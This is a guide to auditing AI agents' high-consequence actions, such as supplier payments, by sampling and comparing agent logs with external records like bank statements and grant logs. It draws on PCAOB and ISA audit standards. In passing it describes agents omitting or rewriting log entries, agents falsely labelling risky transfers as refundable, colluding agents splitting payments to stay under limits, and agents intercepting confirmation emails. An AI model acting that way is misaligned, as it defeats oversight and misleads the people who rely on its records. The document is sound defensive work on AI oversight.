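# Checking High-Consequence AI Agent Actions by Audit Sampling Against External Records

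## Background: why an agent's own log is not enough

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by calling tools that act on other systems. Companies use agents to change program code, send email, open files and pay suppliers. The usual record of what an agent did is a log written by the software that runs the agent. Audit sampling against external records is a way to check that log. An auditor picks out the actions that could do serious harm, draws a sample of them, and compares each sampled action with a record that the agent and its operators did not write and cannot alter, such as a bank statement. The method comes from financial auditing, where the company being audited also keeps the books that the auditor examines.

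The question became pressing in 2026 because agents were increasingly changing things instead of just looking them up. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) sorted 177,000 agent tools by whether they read data, analyse it or modify something outside the model. Over the 16 months sampled, the tools that modify something rose from 27% to 65% of total usage. Most of them do medium-stakes work such as editing files, but some carry out financial transactions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covered millions of interactions with the company's own models. According to Digital Watch's summary, *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, most actions were low-risk and reversible, and only a tiny fraction had irreversible consequences. An auditor who treated all actions alike would therefore spend most of the effort on low-risk ones.

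### The agent, the harness and the log

A language model by itself only produces text. Software called a harness turns some of that text into action. The harness sends the model an instruction and a list of tools it may use. The model replies with a tool call, a short structured message that names one tool and fills in its arguments. For a payment, these are the account to credit, the amount and a reference. The harness passes the call to the outside system, returns the result to the model, and waits for the next call. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) describes this as the model proposing an action and the harness determining the conditions under which the proposal changes anything.

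The harness usually also records the instruction, the calls and the results in an agent log. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes two ways to capture this log. With hooks, the harness emits an event at each prompt, tool call or reply, and a recorder subscribes to those events. With a proxy, a separate program on the path of the model and tool calls copies what passes through it. Either way, the recorder captures only the calls that reach it, so an action that takes another route is not logged.

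The party under audit is the agent system, which consists of the agent, the harness and the team that operates them. An external record is one that the agent system does not write and cannot alter. A proxy can produce such a record if another team runs it and the agent system cannot access the proxy's files.

### One payment and its records

In this invented example, a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. On 2 March a foundry emails an invoice for $18,400, and the company's mail gateway, the server that handles all its email, logs the arrival. A finance manager approves the invoice. The company's identity team runs an authorization server, which issues permissions. This server records the approval as a grant that allows the agent to pay $18,400 to the foundry's account. The manager then tells the agent to pay the invoices due that week.

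The harness logs this instruction and sends it to the model, which returns a tool call for $18,400. The firm that hosts the model keeps its own copy of the exchange. The harness logs the call and forwards it to the bank. The bank accepts the order, debits the company's account and returns a reference number, which the harness also logs. The agent then calls another tool to mark the invoice as paid in the company's accounts. A day later the money reaches the foundry, whose bookkeeper enters the receipt. By then there are eight records of the payment, and the agent system wrote two of them.

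| Record | Writer | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice | Foundry | The amount due and the account to credit |
| Mail gateway log | Gateway, run by the IT team | When the invoice arrived, and from which address |
| Grant log | Authorization server, run by the identity team | Which payment a person allowed, and when |
| Agent log | Harness (agent system) | The instruction, the tool call and the bank's reply, as the harness recorded them |
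| Stored model call | Firm that hosts the model | What passed between harness and model |
| Bank statement | Bank | The money that left the account, with date and payee |
| Entry in the company's accounts | Agent, through a tool (agent system) | That the agent marked the invoice as paid |
| Foundry's ledger | Foundry | That the money arrived |

The agent system wrote both the agent log and the entry in the company's accounts, so their agreement adds little evidence, even though they are stored in different systems. The bank's reference number is similarly weak evidence while the auditor has only the harness's copy. It becomes useful when the auditor finds the same number on the bank's own statement.

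Some live systems already split a payment across several firms. In Visa's pilot with the billing companies BILL and Billtrust, BILL's agent pays invoices by card under the buyer's approved instruction, and Billtrust authenticates the agent before letting it complete the payment in the supplier's portal (The Paypers, *Visa, BILL and Billtrust pilot agentic B2B payments*). The payment needs no human authentication (Smith, *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments*). By contrast, an agent from Coupa, which makes business spending software, prepared 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million in its first five weeks, but a person or a separate system had to approve their release (PYMNTS, *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*). This matters to an auditor because a separate approval system can leave a record that the agent did not write.

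### Why the agent log is weak evidence

Vendors offer agent logs as a safeguard. Tipalti, which sells software for paying suppliers, advertises "a complete audit trail of the agent's actions" for its agent. But the writer of a log can't easily show on its own that the log is complete. In the payment example, the harness might omit a second transfer to the foundry. It might also log the foundry's account number when the money went elsewhere, or log a payment as complete when the bank never received it.

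Ordinary errors are enough to leave gaps in an agent's log. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran several harnesses on programming tasks and recorded the traffic separately, outside the harnesses. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, saved records that lacked some of the model's tool calls in 19 of 28 runs. When the model sent several calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This case is mild because the rejected calls never took effect. In a more serious case, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot reportedly let users access and summarise files without leaving an audit log entry until Microsoft fixed it in August 2025 (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1218*).

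A log may also be unreliable because it has been compromised. An intruder who takes over the harness controls what it writes, and an agent whose tools can reach the log files can rewrite them. For this reason, *Agentic process evidence* keeps the log store and the signing key out of reach of the agent's tools. Deliberate concealment is the hardest case, because a team that wants to hide a failed control may also run the software that would have recorded the failure. Signatures and hash chains expose later changes to a log, but they don't reveal that an entry was false or missing from the start.

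Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered logs with outside records and found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. Nothing in a log showed whether it was one of the 33, and careful reading was a poor substitute for a second record. The researchers made one inconspicuous change to each of 115 logs, then gave the altered copies and the originals to three AI models in separate sessions. Two of the models flagged 49% of the altered copies. The third flagged 85%, but it also flagged 42% of the originals. Human readers, working three to a copy and deciding by majority, caught 37%. When the same AI models used the logs to work out what had gone wrong in a programming task, they named the fault in 74% to 91% of runs, so a log can be a helpful account of events even when its reader has no means of checking it.

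Dai and colleagues also examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. A language model made these judgements, quoting the file and line for each, and a model from another vendor agreed on fifteen of the sixteen. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 papers and documents about agents, published by developers and researchers. They found that 37 clearly described traces for monitoring, while only 4 clearly described a validator independent of the agent. Their count covers public descriptions and may miss controls that companies don't disclose.

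The log is also insufficient for a logical reason that no amount of study can remove. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) compares two possible histories of the same period. In the company's case, every payment the agent made in March had a valid grant in one history. In the other, the agent made the same payments plus one without a grant, which the harness left out of the log. The two logs are identical, so any rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict on both histories. If it declares the month compliant, it is wrong about the second. This holds even on Zhao's generous assumption that the agent system may omit actions but never invents them. Telling the histories apart requires a record that would differ between them, such as the bank statement.

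Financial auditing standards reflect the same concern. *AS 1105*, the audit evidence standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), ranks evidence from a knowledgeable independent source above evidence from inside the company alone. Auditors who rely on information from the company must test its accuracy and completeness, or test the controls over them. They may question staff, but the answers alone are not sufficient evidence. Asking an agent to explain its own payments is a similar inquiry, and its answers deserve no more weight.

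### Vouching and tracing

Auditors use "occurrence" to mean that every recorded action took place, and "completeness" to mean that every action that took place was recorded. A log can lack either one and still have integrity, which means only that nobody has changed the log since it was written.

To test occurrence, the auditor starts from an entry in the agent log and looks for outside evidence of it, which is called vouching. The log records a payment of $18,400 to the foundry on 2 March, so she looks for that debit on the bank statement. If it isn't there, the log entry is false or the payment failed. To test completeness, she works in the other direction, which is called tracing. She starts from a debit on the bank statement, say $9,750 on 11 March, and looks for it in the agent log. If she finds no entry, she needs to find the cause before accusing anyone, because the agent may have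 paid outside the logged path, the harness may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the agent's credentials. Zhao lists the same possibilities for an email that appears in a mail gateway's log but not in the agent's.

Neither procedure can replace the other. An auditor could vouch every entry in the agent log, find a matching debit each time, and still miss the $9,750, because nothing in the log would lead her to it. *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on sampling, makes this point about ordinary accounts: sampling recorded items cannot reveal omitted ones, so the auditor has to select from a source that includes them. To find sales missing from the books, for example, auditors can start from shipping documents. An agent's actions often lack such a source because, as Zhao observes, an agent's log has no independent counterpart by default, and somebody has to arrange for one before the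 agent acts. Payments are easier to check because banks keep statements anyway.

### An unlucky sample and a faulty check

Auditors seldom examine everything, so their conclusions can be wrong by chance. The PCAOB defines this sampling risk as the possibility that a sample leads to a different conclusion from the one the auditor would reach by applying the same test to every item. Suppose the bank statement lists 2,000 payments by the agent in a quarter, and 40 of them (2%) broke the company's payment policy. An auditor who checks 100 payments at random has about a one in eight chance of drawing none of the 40. With 200 payments, the chance falls to about one in seventy. The auditor can therefore calculate sampling risk in advance and reduce it by checking more payments.

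Non-sampling risk covers everything else that can lead the auditor to a wrong conclusion, and a larger sample does not reduce it. Suppose the auditor compares the amount and date of each payment with the bank statement but never compares the account number. A payment that went to a fraudster's account for the right amount on the right day will pass, even if she checks all 2,000 payments. The auditor can also start from the wrong records. PCAOB's example is an auditor who asks a company's customers to confirm the debts recorded in its books, which cannot be relied on to reveal debts that the company never recorded. The remedies are to choose a procedure that fits the question and to supervise the people who carry it out. Non-sampling risk matters for agents because software can easily check every entry in a log. Doing so removes sampling risk for the logged actions but does not detect actions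 missing from the log.

### Audit, monitoring and testing

Organisations also examine agents before deployment and while they run. Testing before deployment shows how an agent behaves under conditions the tester has set up. HarnessAudit, the test framework in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026), places agents among mock services and hides the scoring rules from them. It applies the principle of the external record by gathering evidence through channels the agents cannot manipulate, instead of relying on their own reports. The results can show that an agent is likely to overstep its permissions, but they don't record what it did after deployment, such as whom it paid.

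Live monitoring follows real actions as they happen, so it can prevent harm. A monitor can hold a suspicious payment for approval, which a later audit cannot do. Shi and DiFranzo stress that a checkpoint placed after the payment comes too late. But the monitor has to decide quickly, using only the steps recorded so far. If it gets its information from the harness, it will also miss whatever the harness leaves out.

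An after-the-fact audit starts when the period is over. By then the $9,750 has left the account, though the audit may lead the company to recover it or withdraw the agent's access. The auditor has time to obtain the bank's statement for the whole quarter, including debits that never appeared in the log the monitor relied on.

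## State the claim and decide which actions are high-consequence

An audit begins with a statement that someone wants checked. Companies tend to write these statements for customers, for example "a person approves every external email" or "our agent is safe". An auditor can't compare either statement with records until someone decides what it covers. Regulation doesn't settle this. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging, but, as Zhao points out, it does not specify which records would show whether a given claim is true.

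### From a statement to a checkable claim

Zhao calls a claim auditable when it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy, and the version in force
- the actions and the period covered
- the records that would settle the claim, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and the writer of each
- the decision rule, which links findings to verdicts

Zhao uses the example of an invented firm whose agent emails documents. Zhao restates the claim "A person approves every external email" more precisely, as a claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. Before the agent sends such an email, P-7 requires a signed-in person to approve a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash, a fingerprint that changes if the file changes. The relevant records are the agent log, the authorization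 server's grant log and the mail gateway's delivery log.

The new claim is narrower than the old one. It leaves out emails without attachments, so confidential text pasted into the body of such an email is not audited. It also accepts a single approval for a batch of documents going to one recipient, which a customer might not expect. The auditor should therefore publish the full claim next to the verdict. The parties also need to agree on the wording before they look at the records, because otherwise a company that found an awkward email could change the claim to exclude it.

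The word "approves" needs a definition too. A grant shows that someone signed in and clicked, perhaps without reading. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft on how banks could describe and test their agents. They credit a bank with human approval only if the approval log shows that reviewers take time and sometimes edit or reject proposals. They also suggest planting harmless but incorrect proposals, intercepting them before they take effect, and counting how many the reviewers catch. Singapore's IMDA, the government agency for information technology and media, also advises companies to audit human oversight regularly. A company that wants "approves" to meet this standard has to write it into the policy and record approval times and rejections.

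The period a claim covers matters when the agent changes. In Hsu and colleagues' scheme, a claim about an agent's reliability ordinarily lapses if the bank changes the model or harness in a way that could alter the tested behaviour, or removes a critical control. A claim about past actions is less affected by such changes, because a new model in April can't change what the agent paid in March. But if the company replaces the model in mid-February, a single verdict on the quarter covers two different agents, and the auditor should report on each separately.

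### Three verdicts

Under Zhao's decision rule, a claim is contradicted if the records show that even one action in scope broke the policy. It is supported if the evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope and that all of those actions complied. Otherwise, the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

Some violations consist of an absence, such as a missing grant. The auditor can report a missing grant only if the grant log is complete for the time in question. If the server lost that day's entries, a grant may have existed, so the finding for that action is undecidable.

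Zhao adapts this structure from ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial information. Before accepting such work, a practitioner checks whether suitable criteria exist and whether they can get the evidence they need. In Zhao's version, the policy provides the criteria, the actions and period are the subject matter, and the records are the evidence. The verdicts are not professional assurance opinions, and Zhao has not tested the method.

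Zhao also leaves out sampling. One bad email in a sample contradicts a claim about every email, but a clean sample cannot support that claim, because the auditor hasn't examined the rest. A company that wants a sampled audit therefore has to make a weaker claim about most of its agent's actions, namely that no more than a stated share of them broke the policy. It can still claim that every action followed the policy within a check-all group, which contains the actions serious enough that the auditor examines each one.

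### A written test of consequence

A high-consequence action is one that meets a written test of harm. Two people applying the test to the same action should reach the same answer, and they should be able to do so from facts in external records. Five questions cover most of what agents do:

- **Money:** does the action move or commit more than a set amount?
- **Access:** does it give a person or an agent permissions they did not have?
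- **Outsiders:** does it seriously affect people who did not ask the agent to act?
- **Safety:** could it injure someone?
- **Irreversibility:** is the company unable to undo it alone, quickly and cheaply?

The auditor first identifies the actions that the agent's tools and credentials allow and sorts them by type. She then applies the thresholds to individual actions. A "yes" to any of the first four questions makes an action high-consequence. If she averaged the answers instead, an action that could injure someone might be excluded because it cost little.

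Irreversibility alone is a poor test of whether an action is high-consequence. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for assessing how agents act under risk, rates permanence separately from the sensitivity of the target, since deleting unimportant cache files is permanent but does little harm. Irreversibility is more useful for setting the other thresholds. A company might set the limit at $50,000 for payments it can't recall and higher for orders it can cancel the next day. Granting access should count as high-consequence even if an administrator can withdraw the permission in seconds, because that doesn't undo what someone did with it in the meantime.

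The question about outsiders also needs a threshold, or every external email would qualify. *AURA-Eval* separates the number of people, files or services an action touches from the harm in its content, such as a scheduling error or leaked credentials. Shi and DiFranzo give the example of a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), a framework for classifying unsafe agent behaviour, lists physical and health harm among ten kinds of real-world consequence. A supplier payment will seldom raise the question about safety, but an order of medicines for a hospital could.

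Actions that only read data are easy to underrate because they change nothing. Hsu and colleagues put reading in their lowest class, but their scheme excludes data leaks caused by security flaws. If the claim concerns an agent that opens medical files, the disclosure itself may be the harm, so the auditor should class the action by how sensitive the file is.

### How published classifications compare

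Three schemes published in 2026 rank actions by type. Hsu and colleagues define twelve classes, graded by reversibility and consequence, from reading data to creating further agents. Chen's *Insuring Every Action* uses seven classes in a system that sets aside a reserve against possible loss before allowing an action. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* gives each type of action an irreversibility weight, from 0 for reading to 0.95 for a destructive command.

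| Scheme | Supplier payment | Email to an outsider | New permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues | Class 9 of 12, irreversible | Class 7, hard to reverse | Class 11, irreversible and risk-amplifying |
| Chen | Low or high monetary class, depending on a cap; external commitment if it also binds an outsider | External commitment, which takes priority over all other classes | No class of its own |
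| *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* | 0.90 | 0.80 | No weight of its own |

The schemes rank email differently. Two of them rank a payment above a message, while Chen puts any action that binds an outsider first, including an email to a customer. Chen reasons that a monetary loss can in principle be priced, whereas the company cannot undo an obligation to a third party on its own. That makes sense for an insurer setting reserves, but an auditor who followed the order literally would spend as much effort on routine acknowledgements as on large refunds, so she also needs to check what each message contains.

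They also differ on access. Read literally, Chen's rules would treat adding a permission as a new database row as an "additive write", a class the system allows freely. Hsu and colleagues' ranking suits an audit better, because new access can make every later action more dangerous.

None of the three is enough on its own for a company whose agent mostly pays suppliers. Hsu and colleagues would put nearly all the payments in one class, and *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* would give them all the same weight. The company also needs to sort payments by amount, because action type separates a payment from a file read but not a $40 payment from a $400,000 one. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* presents its weights as defaults, which a company should override where backups or approval steps make an action easier to reverse.

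### Why the agent's own label must not decide

Some agents attach a risk rating to each action they propose. If the auditor checks only the actions rated "high", the agent system determines what the auditor sees. An agent that misreads an invoice may get the payment wrong and, because of the same misreading, rate it as routine. An agent following instructions hidden in a supplier's email may apply whatever rating those instructions specify.

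In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated how false labels affect a control that limits the total risk a group of purchasing agents can take. The control counts each purchase against a shared limit, by an amount that depends on the type of purchase. When purchases were labeled correctly, losses stayed within the limit in all 300 runs. When colluding agents falsely labeled their transfers refundable, losses exceeded the limit in 77% of runs. The control calculated correctly but relied on false labels, and an audit that selected actions by their labels would have the same weakness.

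Mohammadi's remedy is a trusted registry that assigns each action's type from the tool's identity, the request it makes and the receipt that comes back. If the registry can't resolve a type, it applies the most expensive one that matches. Chen's rules similarly use the tool's technical specification and ignore the model's description of its actions. Both approaches depend on whoever writes the specifications. If the team that operates the agent writes them, the audited party still controls the types. The auditor can avoid much of this problem by taking the amount and the payee from the bank statement.

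The agent's rating can still be useful, because the agent may have context that fixed rules miss, such as a remark in an email that makes a small payment look odd. The auditor can add an action to the check-all group because of a high rating, as long as they never remove one because of a low rating.

### Tool call, transaction or task

The auditor also has to decide what counts as one action. The payment to the foundry took two tool calls, produced one debit, and was part of a larger task, paying the week's invoices.

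Tool calls are easy to count in the agent log but often have no counterpart in other records. The harness may repeat a call that timed out, and the mail gateway could log a single call that emails 400 people as 400 deliveries. Whole tasks are too broad. If one of thirty payments in a task broke the policy, a verdict on the task doesn't show how many payments were wrong or how much money they involved.

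For payments, the best unit is usually the transaction as the bank records it, because the auditor can count transactions without relying on the agent system. She should still keep the task's identifier, since some harm is visible only when she looks at the task's steps together. Hsu and colleagues describe a system in which one agent retrieves data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it.

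### Harm split into small actions

Any threshold for single actions can miss a large amount split across several smaller ones. For example, if the limit is $50,000 and the agent sends $60,000 to one supplier as five payments of $12,000, none of the payments reaches the limit. The reason may be innocent, such as five separate invoices, or someone may have chosen the amounts to avoid attention.

The remedy is to apply the threshold to a running total. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, shows why this works in a system that charges for risk. Let E be the total exposure before an action, d the amount the action adds, and Φ a function that never falls as exposure grows. The charge for the action is

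Φ(E + d) − Φ(E).

The charges for a series of actions add up to Φ(final total) − Φ(starting total), however many steps there are, because the intermediate terms cancel. Five payments of $12,000 therefore incur the same total charge as one payment of $60,000. The running total passes $50,000 only at the fifth payment, so the auditor also needs a rule that adds all five payments to the check-all group, not just the fifth.

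In Mohammadi's simulation, a cap of $50,000 per purchase still let an attacker move the full $1.5 million by splitting it into smaller purchases. A limit on the running total held the amount to $459,000, however finely the attacker divided it.

Chen's result holds only for actions that count towards the same total, so the auditor has to define that total broadly:

- **Recipients:** she adds together accounts under common control, since a supplier may have several.
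- **Agents:** she counts payments by all of the company's agents. In Mohammadi's simulation, fifty agents that each obeyed their own limits together exceeded the company's limit by a factor of 2.4 on average.
- **Time:** she uses a rolling window. A total that restarts each Monday would miss $30,000 paid on Sunday and $30,000 paid the next day. When Mohammadi's limit reset at fixed intervals, 72% of a transfer paced over three intervals got through.
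- **Type and currency:** she links equivalent actions, such as refunds and account credits, and converts foreign amounts.

A long window would fill the check-all group with routine business. If the company totalled payments over the whole quarter, for example, a supplier that received $5,000 a week would reach the $50,000 limit in the tenth week. A shorter window keeps the group manageable but lets a fraudster stay below the limit by spreading payments out. The sample may still include those smaller payments, but the auditor is no longer certain to see them.

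### The payment example

In the example, the company originally claimed that "a person approves every supplier payment". The auditor and the company agree on a checkable version of this claim before she reads any records.

| Element | What they agree |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Payment policy, version 2: before the agent pays, a signed-in person must approve a grant that names the supplier's account and the amount |
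| Actions and period | Supplier payments the agent made from 1 January to 31 March |
| Records and writers | Agent log (harness); bank statement (bank); grant log (authorization server, run by the identity team) |
| Decision rule | In the check-all group, every payment must comply. Among the rest, the deviation rate must not exceed a share agreed in advance |

A deviation is a checked payment that breaks the policy. The auditor will check only a sample of the smaller payments, so she will not know their exact deviation rate. Instead, she will compare the agreed share with an upper limit, which is the highest deviation rate consistent with the sample at a stated confidence level.

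A payment belongs in the check-all group if it is $50,000 or more, or if it falls within any seven-day period in which payments to the same supplier, across all the supplier's accounts, total at least $50,000. To apply the second rule at the start and end of the quarter, the auditor also needs the bank statement for the last six days of December and the first six days of April.

The agent log and the bank statement both show 12,000 payments for the quarter, worth $60 million. These payments are the population, meaning all the actions that the sampled audit will reach a conclusion about. The population excludes the $9,750 debit of 11 March because it has no entry in the agent log, and the auditor has to deal with unmatched payments separately. The written test divides the population as follows.

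| Group | Payments | Total value | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check-all group | 200 | $24 million | $120,000 |
| Remaining payments, all under $50,000 | 11,800 | $36 million | about $3,050 |
| Population | 12,000 | $60 million | $5,000 |

The auditor covers 40% of the money by examining 200 payments, fewer than 2% of the total. The remaining payments are too small to justify examining individually, but they make up the other 60% of the money, so she will draw a sample from them.

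## Choose external records and obtain them independently

The claim about supplier payments relies on two external records, the bank statement and the grant log. Before the auditor uses either, she has to know what it leaves out and whether the agent system could have influenced its contents. She also needs a copy the agent system has not handled. None of the sixteen agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record an outsider could check on its own, so the evidence has to come from the services around the agent.

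### What each record captures and misses

No single record covers everything an agent can do. These are the usual candidates.

| Record | Captures | Misses | Who could alter it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank statement | Every debit from one account, with amount, date and destination | Who approved the payment; payments from other accounts | The bank | Usually years |
| Recipient's own files | What arrived, and what the recipient took it to be for | Anything the agent sent to someone else | The recipient | Up to the recipient |
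| Mail gateway log | Sender, recipient and time of each email that passes through | Email sent through another service | The gateway's administrators | Set by the company, often months |
| Network gateway log | Destination, time and size of each connection | The content of encrypted traffic, unless the gateway decrypts it | The network's administrators | Set by the company, often short because the logs are large |
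| Grant log | What a person permitted, and when | Whether the agent used the permission; actions that needed none | The authorization server's administrators | Set by the company |
| Cloud provider's log | Changes to files, servers and permissions in the company's cloud account | Often the reading of individual files, unless the customer turns that on | The provider; sometimes the company's administrators, who can stop logging or delete copies | A default period, longer if the company arranges it |
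| Model provider's stored calls | What the harness sent to the model and what the model returned | What the harness did next | The provider | Often short; some customers arrange for no storage |

The last column is a rough guide, because contracts and settings vary. Before the audit period begins, the auditor should ask each writer how long it keeps its records.

For payments, the bank statement is the strongest record because it lists every debit, including any the agent did not report. But it covers only one account, so it would not show whether the agent also had credentials for a second account or a company card. The auditor should therefore get the list of the company's accounts from the bank, not from the team that runs the agent. PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023), the US standard on confirming information with outside parties, similarly tells auditors to consider asking a bank about other financial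 relationships, such as lines of credit.

The foundry's ledger can show whether the $18,400 arrived, but it won't include payments made to anyone else. The auditor can ask only the recipients she knows about, so their records are good evidence that a particular payment took place, but not that the list of payments is complete.

The model provider's stored calls can show that the model requested a payment of $18,400, because the provider's own computers generated that request. The calls also contain the results of earlier tool calls, but those came from the harness, so a result saying that the bank accepted a payment proves only that the harness sent that message. Anything the harness did without calling the model is missing from the provider's copy. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers has no outside copy of the calls.

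Gateways record only the traffic that passes through them. Zhao advises operators to route consequential actions through a component the agent does not control, and to have that component write the second record. Operators can then block the other routes, for example by allowing outgoing email only through the gateway. Otherwise, the agent could send messages another way and the gateway log could still look clean.

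For agents that open files or change permissions, the cloud provider's log may be the only outside record. If the claim concerns an agent that reads medical files, the company has to turn on read logging before the audited period starts, because nobody can reconstruct those entries later.

### A test of independence

Four questions help the auditor decide whether a record is really external and how far she can rely on its contents:

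1. Who writes the record?
2. Who holds credentials that could change it, delete it or switch it off?
3. Did the writer observe the facts, or copy them from what the agent supplied?
4. Can the record reach the auditor without passing through the agent system?

A product's name may not show who writes the records, because an "audit service" might be a separate system or part of the harness. In *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose that users, agents and outside services each record their own part of an interaction, and that a service separate from the agent stores the records. They accept that the software hosting an agent might also act as its recorder, but warn that this makes collusion possible. Their document is an early draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, and it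 expires in November 2026 unless they renew it.

The auditor should separately check who can change or stop a record, because the party that writes it may not be the only one who can. A cloud provider writes the log of activity in the company's account, but an administrator at the company may be able to stop the logging. If the agent runs with an administrator's credentials, it can stop the logging too. The auditor should ask for a list of every account that had the right to change or stop the record at any time in the period, including accounts the company has since removed.

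Even an unaltered record may largely repeat the agent's own words. The bank acts on the amount and account number in a payment order, so its statement is good evidence of both, but it may print the payee name and reference just as the agent typed them. A debit labelled "Foundry, March invoice" is therefore no evidence that the foundry received the money, and the auditor has to compare account numbers.

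Other records also mix observed and copied information. A mail gateway observes the recipient and the time of delivery but copies the subject line. In Zhao's email example, the gateway computes the hash of each attachment itself. If it stored a hash supplied by the agent instead, the record would show only which file the agent claimed to send. Kuehlewind and Birkholz give the general rule that services receiving requests from agents should record each request as it arrived, not as the agent described it.

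A confirmation counts as external evidence only when the authorization server records it. In Zhao's example, one email has a confirmation from the agent's chat interface but no grant on the authorization server. The interface belongs to the agent system, so its entry is the audited party's own statement that somebody clicked.

How the auditor obtains a record matters because someone could alter a genuine record before it reaches her. If the agent's operators download the bank statement and forward the file, they could have edited it. The auditor can usually fix this by getting a new copy directly from the bank. If some fields in the record were copied from elsewhere, she can ignore them and use only those that the record's writer observed. But a record that the agent system writes or can alter is not external, however carefully she obtains it.

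### Another team in the same company

The identity and IT teams, which keep the grant log and the mail gateway log, are inside the company but outside the agent system. Zhao treats such teams' logs as independent, assuming that they are accurate and that the agent's operators cannot alter them. If both assumptions hold, the logs can expose an agent that paid the wrong account, an intruder who took over the harness, or an operations team that hid its own mistake.

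Records kept by another team in the same company offer much less protection against someone with authority over both teams. An executive could tell the identity team to add a permission grant after a payment had gone out. One person with administrator rights on both systems could change both logs. The auditor can check the organisation chart and administrator lists for shared authority or access, but she cannot rule out a private instruction. When the claim is for customers or a regulator, who may doubt the company as a whole, at least one of the records should come from another firm.

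An outside firm may have its own reasons to mislead. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider whether an outside party is objective and whether it has an incentive to answer inaccurately. A supplier that received the same payment twice may prefer not to mention it, and a supplier that took part in a false invoice will readily confirm that the money arrived. A bank generally has less to gain from misreporting a debit, although a bank employee could collude with a customer.

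Some facts are recorded only inside the company. The bank has a record of $18,400 leaving the account, but not of which manager approved the invoice. The auditor may have to accept the bank's record of the payment and another team's record of the approval. Her report should name the writer of each, so that readers who distrust the company can judge the approval evidence by a stricter standard.

### External confirmation in financial auditing

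Financial auditors have an established procedure, called external confirmation, for obtaining evidence from outsiders. The auditor writes to a third party, such as a bank or a customer, and receives a written answer directly. PCAOB's AS 2310 governs this procedure in the US. The international counterpart is ISA 505, and *ISA (NZ) 505* (2011), the edition from New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB), reproduces parts of it.

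Both standards put the auditor in control of the exchange. She decides what to ask, chooses someone who knows the answer, checks the address, and sends the request. Under AS 2310, if the reply goes to the company instead, she asks the third party to resend it directly to her. If no direct reply follows, she treats the request as unanswered. An unsigned reply, or one from an unexpected address, may be a sign that someone intercepted it.

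Auditors have not always kept that control. PCAOB's notice in the Federal Register (2023) reports that inspectors had continued to find problems with confirmations under the previous standard, and that the board had taken enforcement action, including over the requirement to maintain control of the process.

A positive request asks the third party to reply in every case, while a negative request asks for a reply only if the third party disagrees. Silence after a negative request could therefore mean that the figure is right or that nobody opened the letter. The PCAOB does not accept negative requests alone as sufficient evidence. ISA 505 allows an auditor to rely on them alone only if the items are numerous, small and similar, the auditor has assessed the risk as low and tested the company's controls, and the auditor expects very few errors and knows of no reason why recipients would ignore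 the request. The UK Financial Reporting Council's *Proposed International Standard on Auditing (UK) 505 (Revised)* (2023) would prohibit negative requests altogether.

Positive requests can also fail, because a busy clerk may agree with the printed figure without looking it up. The auditor can instead send a blank form that asks the third party to fill in the amount. This gives better evidence, but fewer third parties reply because it takes them more effort.

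If nobody answers a positive request, the auditor follows up and then turns to alternative procedures. For money that customers owe the company, she can examine later receipts or shipping documents. For money the company owes, she can examine later payments, letters from suppliers or the warehouse's record of goods received. A spoken answer alone does not count as a confirmation under either standard. ISA 505 recognises that alternative procedures sometimes cannot replace the reply, for instance when the information exists only outside the company. In that case, the missing reply affects the auditor's opinion. An unexpectedly high or low number of replies can also indicate a fraud risk.

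Management sometimes refuses to let the auditor send a request, often because of a dispute with the third party. ISA 505 requires her to ask for the reason, seek evidence that it is valid, and reconsider the risk of fraud. If she finds the refusal unreasonable, she reports it to those who oversee the company, usually the board.

Auditors do not always need to send a letter. For cash, the PCAOB lets them look up the information directly in the bank's system. The FRC's draft treats access through a web portal or a software interface as a form of confirmation. It cautions, however, that an interface may show that amounts are accurate but not that the list is complete. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) is revising its standard, ISA 505, partly to reflect such technology. According to the IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026), the board will review a draft in December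 2026 and, if it approves the draft, open a public consultation in February 2027. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan 2024-2027* (2026) sets the first quarter of 2028 as the target for the final text.

### What carries over to agents

The auditor's control of the exchange matters more when an agent handles the company's email, because an agent with access to the finance mailbox could read a confirmation request, answer it or delete the reply. The auditor should use her own address and keep the correspondence out of any mailbox the agent can open. The signed supply contract would be a safer source for the foundry's contact details than the supplier file. If a fraudster tricked the agent into changing the details in that file, the auditor's request would go to the fraudster.

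The PCAOB's rule on intermediaries also suits vendors that store logs. When a service carries requests and replies between the auditor and a third party, the auditor has to test the service's protections against interception and alteration. She also has to find out whether the audited company could override those protections, for example through ownership or a contractual right, and must not use the service if it could. Likewise, if a company paid an outside vendor to store its agent's logs under a contract that let the company edit or delete entries, storing the logs with the vendor would add little assurance.

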